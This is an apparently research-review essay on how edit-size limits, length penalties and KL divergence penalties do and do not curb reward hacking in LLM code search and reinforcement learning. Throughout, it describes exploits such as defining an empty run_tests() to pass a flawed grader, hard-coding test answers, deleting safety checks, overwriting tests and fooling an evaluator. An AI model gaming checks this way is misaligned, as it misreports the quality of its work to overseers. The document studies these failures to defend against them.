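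An LLM may keep returning to a few designs even when its changes aren't restricted. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had LLMs make 300 successive changes to small programs that steer an agent around a grid, and accepted every valid change. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared. Classical random edits did not converge in a comparable way. The result suggests that many small edits won't necessarily produce a large change overall, but the experiment didn't score the programs, so it doesn't show how much they could change under selection.

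### One token can change what a program does

A small edit can change what a program does, and a large edit can leave its behaviour unchanged, as Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) show in *When Models Edit Too Much* with 400 short Python functions. They planted one or two small bugs in each function, such as a reversed comparison, and kept only the versions that failed the tests. None of these bugs needs changes on more than two lines to repair, and half need a change to only one token, so a one-token edit is often enough to break a working function.

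GPT-5.4 repaired an off-by-one error by deleting five lines and inserting 60, although a one-line fix passed the same five tests. The extra code checked inputs, converted data types and masked missing values. It did not affect the test results, but it could easily change the results on other inputs.

Zhu and colleagues measure over-editing as the share of tokens the model changes minus the share the known repair changes. Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average was 0.195. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. Reinforcement learning lowered one model's score to 0.050 on kinds of bugs it had not seen in training, where 78.2% of its repairs succeeded.

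Small edits are also easier to check. When three experienced developers compared pairs of working repairs, the majority found the repair with less excess editing easier to review in 94.8% of the decided cases. This is a good reason to prefer small edits when a person will read them, but in most automated searches people read at most a few of the hundreds of child programs.

### CROCODIL: a reward for small edits

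*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method to stop LLMs from rewriting code that another LLM wrote. The researchers had noticed that models tend to change such code more than their own, for example by renaming variables to suit their own style. Four open-weight models edited their own code less in 14 of 16 comparisons, though only seven of these differences were statistically significant.

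The method measures the size of an edit as

*D* = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1),

so an edit scattered over many lines counts as larger than a compact one with the same number of characters. It then compares the model's edit with the one that a human developer made for the same task, and computes a similarity reward

*R*ₛᵢₘ = 1 / (1 + *a* · *D*ₘₒ𝒹ₑₗ / *D*_developer),

where *a* sets how steeply the reward falls. The training used *a* = 0.33. The developer's edit serves as an estimate of how much change the task needs.

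The similarity reward alone would be highest if the model left the code unchanged, so Zhong and colleagues multiply it by an execution reward. That execution reward gives 0.2 if the program builds, up to 0.4 for passing tests that the old code already passed, and up to 0.4 for passing tests that the old code failed.

They trained Olmo3 7B on 355 tasks from projects written in Rust, then tested it on other projects. Olmo3 7B is a small open model that had edited the most aggressively of the five they had tested. In the table, an edit distance of 0 is the smallest edit that any of seven editors made on a task, and 1 is the largest.

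| Model that wrote the original code | Edit distance before / after training | Edits passing all tests before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | 0.54 / 0.20 | 16.92% / 19.07% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 / 0.22 | 16.23% / 18.42% |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.47 / 0.21 | 24.05% / 20.25% |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.51 / 0.24 | 20.00% / 25.33% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 / 0.15 | 12.36% / 20.85% |

Edits shrank by half or more, and success rates rose in every case except on Olmo3 7B's own code, where successes fell from 19 to 16 out of 79 tasks. A prompt with strict instructions to change as little as possible did not reliably reduce edit size.

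The training also made the model edit too little. It returned the code unchanged in 19.94% of cases, all of them failures because the researchers had removed every task that the unedited code already passed. It also tended to skip small but necessary changes, such as using a new name throughout the rest of a function.

Zhong and colleagues counted how many edits passed the tests, but they didn't measure reward hacking, because they didn't check whether any edits passed by removing a feature or storing an answer. CROCODIL shows that a reward can make edits smaller without lowering success rates much, but it doesn't show whether smaller edits are less likely to involve reward hacking.

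### What the reward pays for a five-character exploit

Under this formula, a degenerate edit can earn a higher similarity reward than an edit the size of the developer's fix. If *a* = 1 and the developer's fix changed 40 characters on 2 lines, its size is 41 × 3 = 123, and an edit of the same size earns 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. A degenerate edit that changes 5 characters on 1 line, like the dropped slice, has a size of 6 × 2 = 12 and earns 1/(1 + 12/123), or 0.91.

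The similarity reward is therefore higher for the exploit, and only the execution reward can reverse that ranking. The table shows the product of the two rewards for several invented edits.

| Edit | *D* | Execution reward | Total at *a* = 1 | Total at *a* = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix of the developer's size | 123 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Correct fix, 99 characters on 5 lines | 600 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
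| Exploit that passes every test | 12 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Small edit that passes the old tests and half of the new ones | 12 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| No edit, if the old code still builds and passes the old tests | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An exploit that the tests miss earns a higher reward than the complete fix at either setting. A small edit that fixes only half the problem also earns more than the complete fix, even at the value of *a* used in training. Because the rewards are multiplied, a model can give up some correctness for a shorter edit, just as a program can break a constraint to score better when the penalty weight is low.

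Leaving the code unchanged also scores higher than the correct fix at *a* = 1, and at *a* = 0.33 it scores higher than any correct fix more than about twice the size of the developer's. This may have contributed to the unchanged outputs, but it can't account for all of them, because other parts of the program often change along with the function, and in the evaluation the unchanged code built in only 19% to 37% of cases, depending on which model had written it.

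DirectFix avoided trading correctness for a smaller edit by minimising the change only among repairs that passed the tests. An optimiser could do the same by using edit size only to break ties between valid programs with equal scores. This would stop a half-finished edit from winning because it is small, but an exploit that passes every test could still win.

A search for a new algorithm also has no finished edit to supply the denominator, so nobody knows in advance how much code a better load balancer, for example, will have to change. CROCODIL's training tasks came with a developer's finished edit, so the reward could allow large changes where the task needed them.

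### Penalties on program length

Cheng and colleagues suggest using size differently, by penalising lines of code to discourage programs that hard-code their answers. The idea is that a list of stored answers grows with every case it covers, while a general rule doesn't. They don't report testing the penalty.

The effect of a length penalty depends on how the program stores the answers. If an evaluator has 200 test cases and subtracts 0.001 per line, a table with one answer per line loses 0.2, but the same table on a single long line loses only 0.001. Counting characters instead of lines would remove that difference, but it would not help when the genuine program is longer than the table. In Zhao and colleagues' search for a C compiler, the table of stored results was less than half as long as the genuine compiler, so a length penalty would have favoured the exploit. A length penalty also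 rewards patches that delete safety checks and rarely used features, as GenProg's did.

The Berkeley study's evidence for short programs comes mainly from the router-measurement task, where Cheng and colleagues report that OpenEvolve's 174-line program generalised better than GEPA's 868-line one. The two programs came from different optimisers, and the published settings include no lines-of-code penalty. With GPT-5, the average scores were 0.930 for OpenEvolve and 0.916 for GEPA, a smaller difference than the variation between runs. With Gemini 3 Pro, the gap was clearer, at 0.954 for OpenEvolve and 0.850 for GEPA.

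On Cloudcast, by contrast, GEPA's programs averaged 537 lines and OpenEvolve's 175, yet GEPA found much cheaper routes with GPT-5 and did about as well as OpenEvolve with Gemini. According to the study, length doesn't inherently predict how well a program works, but very long programs should still be filtered out, because GPT-5's longer code for controlling network congestion contained memory errors that Gemini's shorter code did not.

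OpenEvolve has a setting that caps program length, which the researchers left at 60,000 characters. Its programs averaged 262 lines, and a program of that length would need about 229 characters per line to reach the cap, so the cap probably never affected the search.

### Which edits raise the score

A limit on edit size is cheap if the valuable edits are small. Pelleriti and colleagues examined this with EvoTrace, their dataset of search runs, by having an LLM label each edit with one or more of nine types. Tuning numerical settings was the most common type, but others were more likely to raise the score:

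- edits that added or removed an external library had 3.58 times the odds of an improvement;
- edits that made the same computation cheaper had 1.61 times the odds;
- edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm had 1.55 times the odds.

The figure for libraries is the least certain because it rests on 104 edits and because libraries are the only type on which the LLM's labels did not agree well with a human's. Most edits had several labels, so the odds don't isolate the effect of each type.

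Some of the useful edits were small, such as one that took a few lines to replace a full sort with a function that finds only the largest items. Another useful edit brought in two numerical libraries and expanded a three-line passage to 127 lines. A 20-line cap would have allowed the first edit and blocked the second.

A tight cap on edit size mostly limits the search to tuning, which doesn't need an LLM. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and used a standard tuning method to adjust their constants, with 24 evaluations per program. Tuning improved 22 of the 36. In 15 cases they compared the tuned program with the final best program from the same run, and the tuned program matched or beat it in 13.

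Whether a model writes diffs or whole programs seems to matter as well. On one contest problem, the researchers measured the share of changed lines that repeated an earlier deleted line with only the numbers changed. For the same model, the share was 20% when it wrote diffs and 2% when it wrote whole programs. The difference is large, though one problem is not much evidence.

EvoTrace provides less evidence about the effect of removing parts of an evolved program. The paper lists removal among the experiments that its replay tool supports, but reports no results from it. Its closest example is an edit that deleted the final phase of a geometric search and raised the score by 0.067. That edit also changed several constants, so it is unclear whether the deleted phase had been lowering the score. Testing removals systematically could be useful against reward hacking, because removing a branch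 that matters only on the public test inputs would lower the public score and leave the held-out score unchanged.

### How edit caps leak

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) discusses the practical weaknesses of edit caps in systems that optimise an LLM's prompt. The paper is about plain-language instructions, but most of its points also apply to code.

A cap on the number of edits doesn't cap the amount of text, because one edit can replace a large block. *LEVI* limits the lines per block but not the number of blocks, which leaves a similar gap. A cap on each iteration doesn't limit the total across iterations, so many small accepted edits can gradually add a lot of information about the test cases to the prompt or program. A short rule can also encode something compact, such as the identifier of a test case, as the kernel that checked for *d* = 2 did in a single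 condition.

Wahi also describes a production system in which an LLM judge graded another LLM's explanations of its findings. A prompt change made the explanations use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. The effect depended on which words the change added, which a word count would not have shown.

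Wahi therefore recommends recording the total length, the cumulative change, any added examples, and any text reused from the evaluation. Where possible, the system should also measure how its behaviour changes on a separate set of inputs. For a program, this could mean running parent and child on the same fresh inputs and comparing their outputs. That comparison would have exposed the missing slice, because the child returned every token position. A large difference isn't necessarily bad in an optimiser, though. A better van planner should produce different routes, so the comparison has to focus on output invariants, the properties that must stay the same.

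### What a cumulative limit costs

A limit on total change from the seed stops small edits from adding up, but it also rules out every program beyond that limit. If the limit is 80 changed lines and the best algorithm differs from the seed in 150, the search can't find that algorithm however long it runs, but it can still drop a slice, which changes only one line.

With a cap of 20 lines per edit, the search could still reach the algorithm, but it would need at least eight edits, which is more than the median lineage in EvoTrace. Each of the seven unfinished versions would also have to score well enough to become a parent, even though a partly written new algorithm often works worse than the complete old one.

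If a limit on total change counts the text of every edit along a lineage, lines that the search deletes and later restores count against it twice, even though they end up unchanged. Comparing the current program directly with the seed avoids this.

Searches can have trouble getting far from the seed program even without a limit. According to *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, an LLM that modifies programs acts as a local refiner and does not find structurally distant designs by itself. The paper advises starting from a program that already scores well. A cumulative limit would make the choice of seed even more important.

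However, the strongest seed doesn't always lead to the best result. For scheduling work on cheap cloud machines, Cheng and colleagues got better results from a simple greedy seed than from the best published policy. On the table-ordering task, the score stayed at 0.74 when every island started from the same published program, but reached 0.7755 with a varied set of seeds. A search with a cumulative limit could also start from several different programs and give each its own allowance.

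ShinkaEvolve, by Lange and colleagues, by contrast puts no cap on the size of a rewrite and screens out children that are too similar to existing programs. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, an LLM decides whether the new program is meaningfully different. A child that had lost only a slice would probably exceed the threshold. The LLM might then discard it as a duplicate, or accept it as novel because it behaves very differently.

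A compromise is to update the reference program during the run. Once the best program has passed its output invariants, a held-out test and a human review, it could replace the seed as the program from which the optimiser measures total change. The search could then move any distance from the seed in stages, with the same checks at each stage. But if an exploit passed the checks, it would become the new reference, and the limit would make it harder for the search to move away from it.

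## Divergence penalties: what they bound and how edit limits differ

Cheng and colleagues justify capping the number of lines changed from a reference program by comparing the cap to the KL penalty used in training language models, which lowers a model's reward as it drifts away from a reference model. A small KL divergence comes with a mathematical guarantee, though a fairly weak one. That guarantee does not automatically extend to edit limits, because KL divergence measures how much a model's behaviour changes, while an edit limit measures changes to a program's text.

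### Measuring how far a model has moved

KL divergence compares two probability distributions *P* and *Q* over the same outcomes:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) · log(*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes *y* and the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as *P* puts more weight on outcomes that are rare under *Q*.

Suppose people ask a reference model for a delivery planner. In 99% of cases it writes an honest program, and in 1% it writes one that skips villages. After training, the model skips villages in 10% of cases. The divergence of the trained model from the reference is

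0.9 · log(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.01) ≈ −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144.

With the two models swapped, the result is 0.071, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, gives the usual form of the penalty. Training maximises

expected score − *b* · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and *b* is the penalty weight. The best possible model under this objective is

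π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) · exp(*S*(*y*)/*b*) / *Z*,

where *S*(*y*) is the score of output *y*, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π\* into the objective, which then equals *b* · log *Z* − *b* · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term is fixed, and the second is largest when π equals π\*.

The optimum is therefore the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If the honest planner scores 0.6 and the one that skips villages scores 1.0, the exploit's share of the output depends on *b* as follows.

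| Penalty weight *b* | Share of programs that skip villages |
|---|---|
| No training (reference model) | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 36% |
| 0.05 | 97% |

The formula uses only an output's score and its probability under the reference model. An excellent, legitimate planner with the same score of 1.0 and the same reference probability of 1% would gain exactly as much as the exploit. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that, with a pass-or-fail score, training makes more answers pass without changing the mix of passing answers. If one in eight of the reference model's passing answers to a question is an exploit, one in eight will still be an exploit at the optimum, whatever the value of *b*.

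### The previous version or a fixed reference

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a single large update can move a policy into a region where it performs badly and recovers slowly. TRPO and PPO, the two training methods that Cheng and colleagues name in their comparison, both address this problem.

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, 2015) looks for the best update whose average KL divergence from the current policy stays below a fixed limit. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, 2017) replaces that limit with a simpler rule. It divides each action's new probability by its old one and stops rewarding changes that take this ratio outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) describes PPO's rule as an attempt to approximate the kind of limit that TRPO enforces precisely.

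Each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, so these methods limit the change in each update but not the total change. If an exploit starts with a probability of 1% and each update multiplies that probability by 1.2, it reaches 55% after 22 updates. The divergence for each update is at most 0.017, and the sum over all 22 is about 0.07, but the divergence between the first policy and the last is 1.86.

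A penalty against a fixed reference model measures the total distance the trained model has moved from it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how this works in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model trained on people's preferences supplies the score. For every token, the training system subtracts *b* times the logarithm of the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability under the reference model. Lambert recounts that the first work to train language models this way, in 2019, set a target for the divergence and adjusted *b* by up to 2% per step to stay near it.

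A cap on the lines changed in each edit resembles TRPO and PPO because it limits how far a child program can move from its parent but not how much change accumulates over many edits. TRPO and PPO limit the size of each step to keep training stable, and they don't stop a policy from moving towards an exploit in many small steps. A limit on total change from the seed program corresponds to a penalty on divergence from a fixed reference policy.

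### What a small divergence guarantees

In the paper that also discusses the practical weaknesses of edit caps, Wahi works out what a small divergence guarantees. Let the gap be a model's average score minus its average true value, with both on the same scale. Suppose the scoring error, the score minus the true value of a single output, always lies in an interval of width *M*. Then

|gap(π) − gap(π_ref)| ≤ *M* · √(KL(π ‖ π_ref) / 2).

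The proof first uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference in any event's probability between two distributions to at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between them. It then uses the fact that moving a share *q* of the model's probability to other outputs can change its average error by at most *q* times *M*.

With *M* = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the gap can change by at most √0.01, or 0.1. In the planner example, suppose the score overrates every village-skipping program by 1 and rates the others correctly. As the exploit becomes more common, the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.10, an increase of 0.09. The divergence for this shift is 0.144, and the bound allows a change of up to 0.27.

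The guarantee covers only the change in the gap. If the reference model's programs already score 0.4 too high on average, a perfect KL limit preserves that error. The true value can also fall while the gap stays within the bound. Once the divergence reaches 2, the bound equals *M* and gives no information, because the gap can never change by more than *M*.

The bound is also only an upper limit, so a method that stays closer to the reference isn't necessarily safer. Wahi shows this with three possible outputs, all worthless, each with a reference probability of 1/3. The score wrongly gives the second output a 1. One class of policies contains the reference and a policy with probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, which has a divergence of 0.280 and makes the second output less likely than the reference does. The other class contains the reference and a policy with probabilities of 1/3, 0.4 and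 4/15, which makes the second output more likely even though its divergence is only 0.013.

The distant policy moved away from the overrated output, so its gap is 0.15. The largest gap in its class is 1/3, which is the reference's gap. The nearby policy moved towards the overrated output and has a gap of 0.4.

### Rare errors and common errors

Wahi's second example has five outputs and two faulty scores. The last column, added to his figures, shows the divergence of a model that produces only that row's output.

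| Output | Reference probability | True value | Score A | Score B | KL if the model produces only this output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.83 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 3.35 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 5.30 |

Score A is too high for two poor outputs that the reference model rarely produces. Score B is too high for the model's most common output, which is worthless. The reference model's outputs have an average true value of 0.31.

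Wahi calculated what three methods would do with each score. The first reweights the outputs by exp(*S*/*b*) with smaller and smaller values of *b*. The second draws *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The third, a stand-in for changing a prompt, can shift the probabilities only in one fixed pattern and by a limited amount.

Under score A, reweighting raises the true value to about 0.67, but the value then falls to 0.40 at *b* = 0.05. Selection raises it to 0.68, but it then falls towards 0.10 as *n* grows and output e is selected almost every time. The restricted method ends at 0.60 because it can't move far enough from the reference to produce only e. A limit on divergence helps here because the useful outputs are closer to the reference than the exploits are.

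Under score B, reweighting and selection make the results worse from the start. The restricted method does no better, ending with a score of 0.87 and a true value of 0.04. Any divergence limit loose enough to allow a model that always produces the best output, c, also allows one that produces only the worthless output, a, because the first diverges from the starting model by 1.83 and the second by only 0.69 (last column of the table).

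These numbers are invented, but both kinds of error occur in code. GenProg's deletions were the common kind, because two of its three random edits removed a statement. The program that redefined a list's length to deceive an AlphaEvolve evaluator was presumably the rare kind.

### Code search with a frozen model

Most code optimisers never train the model that writes the edits. They change only the prompt and which programs they keep. Selection still changes the distribution of output programs, so KL divergence can describe its effect.

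The simplest case is a single round in which the optimiser draws *n* programs from the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Wahi quotes a result by Beirami and colleagues that limits the divergence of the winner from an ordinary draw:

KL ≤ log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Combined with the bound on the gap, this gives the following limits for *M* = 1.

| Programs drawn | Largest possible KL | Largest change in the gap according to the bound |
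|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.01 (no information) |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.34 (no information) |

The divergence bound guarantees nothing when selecting from 20 or more programs, but selection can still avoid exploits. If one program in 500 contains an exploit with the top score, the best of 100 programs will contain it about 18% of the time. Calculating this estimate requires knowing how common the exploit is, which can't be determined from the divergence bound.

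An evolutionary search also changes the prompt between rounds. The winner of the first round becomes the parent in the next prompt, and the formula then compares the second winner with what the model usually writes for that new prompt. Suppose the first winner skips villages and 90% of its children also skip them. Choosing among those children may add almost no divergence relative to the new prompt, but the divergence is already at least 5.3 relative to the original prompt, under which one program in 500 skipped villages.

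Adding up the divergence from each round doesn't solve this, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The total can far exceed the sum of the steps, as it did in the example with 22 updates. Treating a whole run as the best of 1,000 draws doesn't work either, since the formula assumes independent draws from a single distribution. Limiting the prompt's length restricts the number of possible prompts, but Wahi notes that it gives no useful numerical bound on the divergence they can cause.

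An optimiser could try to apply a real KL penalty. Lambert estimates the divergence by scoring the generated tokens under both models and subtracting the log-probabilities. For a frozen model, the optimiser would compare a child program's probability under the current and original prompts. Wahi warns that providers of hosted models may not expose the necessary log-probabilities, and that estimates for long outputs can be expensive or noisy. The penalty would also discourage discoveries, because a new algorithm, like a hack, is improbable under the original prompt.

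### Why edit size is not a divergence

Wahi distinguishes constraints on an artifact, such as a limit on the number of edits to a prompt, from constraints on behaviour, such as a KL limit. The bound on the gap requires a constraint on behaviour, which an edit limit can't replace.

KL divergence is a poor measure of how differently two ordinary programs behave. Each program gives one fixed output for every input, so the divergence for an input is zero if the outputs match and infinite if they differ. A more useful measure is *q*, the share of inputs for which the outputs differ. If the score and the true value depend only on the outputs, the gap can change by at most *M* · *q*. The table compares *q* with the amount of changed text for some invented edits.

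| Edit | Lines changed | Inputs with a different output |
|---|---|---|
| Rename every variable and split a long function into ten | 300 | none |
| Replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one | 40 | none |
| Change `return +d` to `return -d` | 1 | all except those where `d` is 0 |
| Return a stored answer for the one input that the tests use | 3 | at most one |

The third edit replaces a single character and reverses the result almost everywhere, while the first changes 300 lines without affecting any output.

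The stored answer also shows that a small *q* doesn't always rule out reward hacking. The program behaves as before on nearly every input that users will supply, but its test score may go from failing to perfect. Wahi's bound and its counterpart for programs both assume that the score and the true value are averages over the same inputs. If the tests contain a few inputs that are rare in practice, the score can rise while the true value stays the same.

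Measuring *q* exactly is often impossible. Cheng and colleagues give the example of rewritten database queries, where no general procedure can decide whether two versions are equivalent. An optimiser can still test a sample of inputs. If parent and child agree on 300 random inputs, their outputs differ on less than about 1% of inputs, with 95% confidence.

This works for a sorting routine or a GPU kernel, where the correct output is fixed. A better route planner should change most of the routes, so *q* would be close to 100% and the bound would be too loose to be useful.

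### Where the penalty itself fails

The formal guarantee needs a limit *M* on the scoring error. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues showed that it can fail without one if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

If the probability that an output's score is too high by at least *t* is 1/*t*² under the reference model, an error of a million or more has a probability of one in a trillion. A model that produces such outputs 0.1% of the time raises its average score by at least 1,000, with a divergence of only about 0.02. The other 99.9% of its output is unchanged, so the true value hardly changes. With still larger and rarer errors, the average score can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the probability of an error fell exponentially, as exp(−*t*), the same shift would have a divergence of about 1,000, and even a moderate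 penalty weight would make the penalty exceed the gain in score.

Some circle-packing exploits in Vesper's runs received enormous scores, so extreme errors of this kind are realistic in code search. But an evaluator that rejects mathematically impossible scores bounds the error again.

Another weakness is that a change confined to a few tokens adds little divergence, because the divergence is summed over all the tokens in an output. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves a version of this for models that learn without an answer key and are rewarded when an answer agrees with the majority of their own answers. Such a model can earn the reward by always giving the same final answer, which adds much less divergence than changing the reasoning that leads up to it.

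If the reference model would leave out a safety check 1% of the time, a code optimiser that always leaves it out has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from that model. One that writes a new algorithm by changing 200 token choices, each adding 0.1 on average, has a divergence of 20. A KL penalty can therefore favour a small exploit over a large improvement, as an edit limit does.

In *Correlated Proxies*, which also supplied the stricter definition of reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing the states that policies reach instead of the actions they choose. Suppose a coding agent takes 100 actions per task, and its first action can be to overwrite the tests. The reference model does this 1% of the time and the trained model 50% of the time, but otherwise they act identically. Averaged over the 100 actions, the divergence is only 0.016. Yet the trained model does half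 its work in projects with overwritten tests, compared with 1% for the reference model. A divergence over visited states would capture that difference in full.

A divergence penalty also needs a reference policy that performs well. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) note that KL penalties can produce good language models if the reference is already good enough. They study tasks where it isn't, and repair the reward instead. People compare the trained policy's behaviour with the reference's, and the method uses these comparisons to learn a correction that mainly lowers rewards that were too high. It needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

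Code search often lacks a good reference too, because a program that stays close to a crude seed is useless. Repairing the evaluator when an exploit appears is closer to what Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do. The Berkeley team made this kind of repair for the missing experts.

Experiments on chatbots cast doubt on divergence penalties before they became an issue in code. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that adding the penalty did not measurably improve results as scored by a more reliable judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that learned from another language model's verdicts. The trained model exploited the judge in much the same way at every penalty weight the researchers tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

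### Experiments with models that write code

The results for code are more favourable, at least in one experiment. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The grader had a known flaw. It accepted the model's own test function, `run_tests()`, as long as it ran without an error, so the model could get full marks by defining a test that checked nothing. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it included such a test and the solution was wrong.

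| Training | Correct solutions | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without a penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| With a KL penalty under a different prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated the exploit but also most of the improvement. The variant in the last row prevented most of the hacking and kept most of the improvement. In this variant, the model trains with a system prompt that gives it the role of a programmer. The penalty applies only to its answers under the default prompt, so the model can change its behaviour as a programmer more freely. The differences in accuracy are uncertain, since the standard deviations range from 1.8 to 6.3 percentage points, but the drop in hacking is far too large to be noise.

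The formula for the optimum suggests that the penalty didn't remove the incentive to hack. At the weight used, 0.05, if a hack scored one point more than an honest failure, the optimum would multiply its odds by exp(20), or about 485 million, so even a one-in-a-million exploit would dominate. A more likely explanation for the penalty's success is that the model rarely or never produced the exploit, so training had nothing to reinforce. The researchers suggest the same mechanism for their variant. A longer run or a model that had already learned the exploit might give a different result.

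An experiment by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute fits this explanation. Their prompts described flaws in the coding environment and told the models not to use them, but the models learned to exploit them both with and without a KL penalty.

How widely an exploit works may also matter. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the probability the model gave to accepted answers. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, this share fell to 2.5% after training. When it was the same for all 64, the share averaged 16%, but results varied widely and half of the ten runs ended below 13%. With larger training steps, the share rose sharply in all ten runs.

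The reason is that the model uses the same weights for every problem. Training on a problem that accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely everywhere, while training on one that rejects it makes it less likely. An empty `run_tests()` works on every LeetCode problem in the flawed environment, so none of them makes it less likely. If a trick worked on only one problem, training on the others would discourage it. The theoretical optimum doesn't include this effect, because it treats each problem separately.

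*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the divergence penalty only to the model's predictions of the prompt tokens, not to its response. It reports that this kept hacking below 3% on three tasks where standard training led to rates of up to 100%, without reducing accuracy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded coding models for increasing their own confidence, which eventually makes their answers short and uniform. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 moderately slowed this collapse.

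Comparisons between such studies also depend on how each one computes the penalty. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) shows that the penalty in GRPO, a popular training method also used in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, is a biased approximation of the intended penalty. Two experiments with the same penalty weight may therefore restrict their models differently.

### Why training recipes are dropping the penalty

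Developers have been dropping the KL penalty for tasks that a program can check. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) cite the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples and explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Lambert adds two newer models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He also worked on TMax, a recipe for training agents that operate a computer through text commands. A small penalty made collapses less severe in TMax but lowered the reward, so the final recipe leaves it out.

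Lambert cites evidence that, even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model, because the model learns from its own outputs. Current recipes also limit the drift that can arise in long agent tasks between the copy of the model that produces the actions and the copy in training. Learning from mismatched data makes training unstable, so recipes such as those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two copies. Like TRPO, these recipes keep a model close to a recent version of itself, not to a fixed reference.

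Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with gradient regularisation. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the model would lose most of the gain. The method penalises steep slopes to steer training towards flatter regions, where they expect the reward to be more accurate. It did better than a KL penalty in their chat and mathematics experiments, but they didn't test it on code. Their proof assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, and they acknowledge that the method may not prevent a model from settling in a flat region where the reward is wrong.

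In one study, resetting the reference during training improved the results of a KL penalty. Updating the reference program during a code search is similar, and both are risky if the new reference contains an exploit.

Lambert argues that the KL penalty's role has declined partly because rewards from automatic checks are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. Whether this holds depends on the check. The LeetCode grader ran real code and returned a definite result, yet a model trained without a penalty cheated in about half of its answers.
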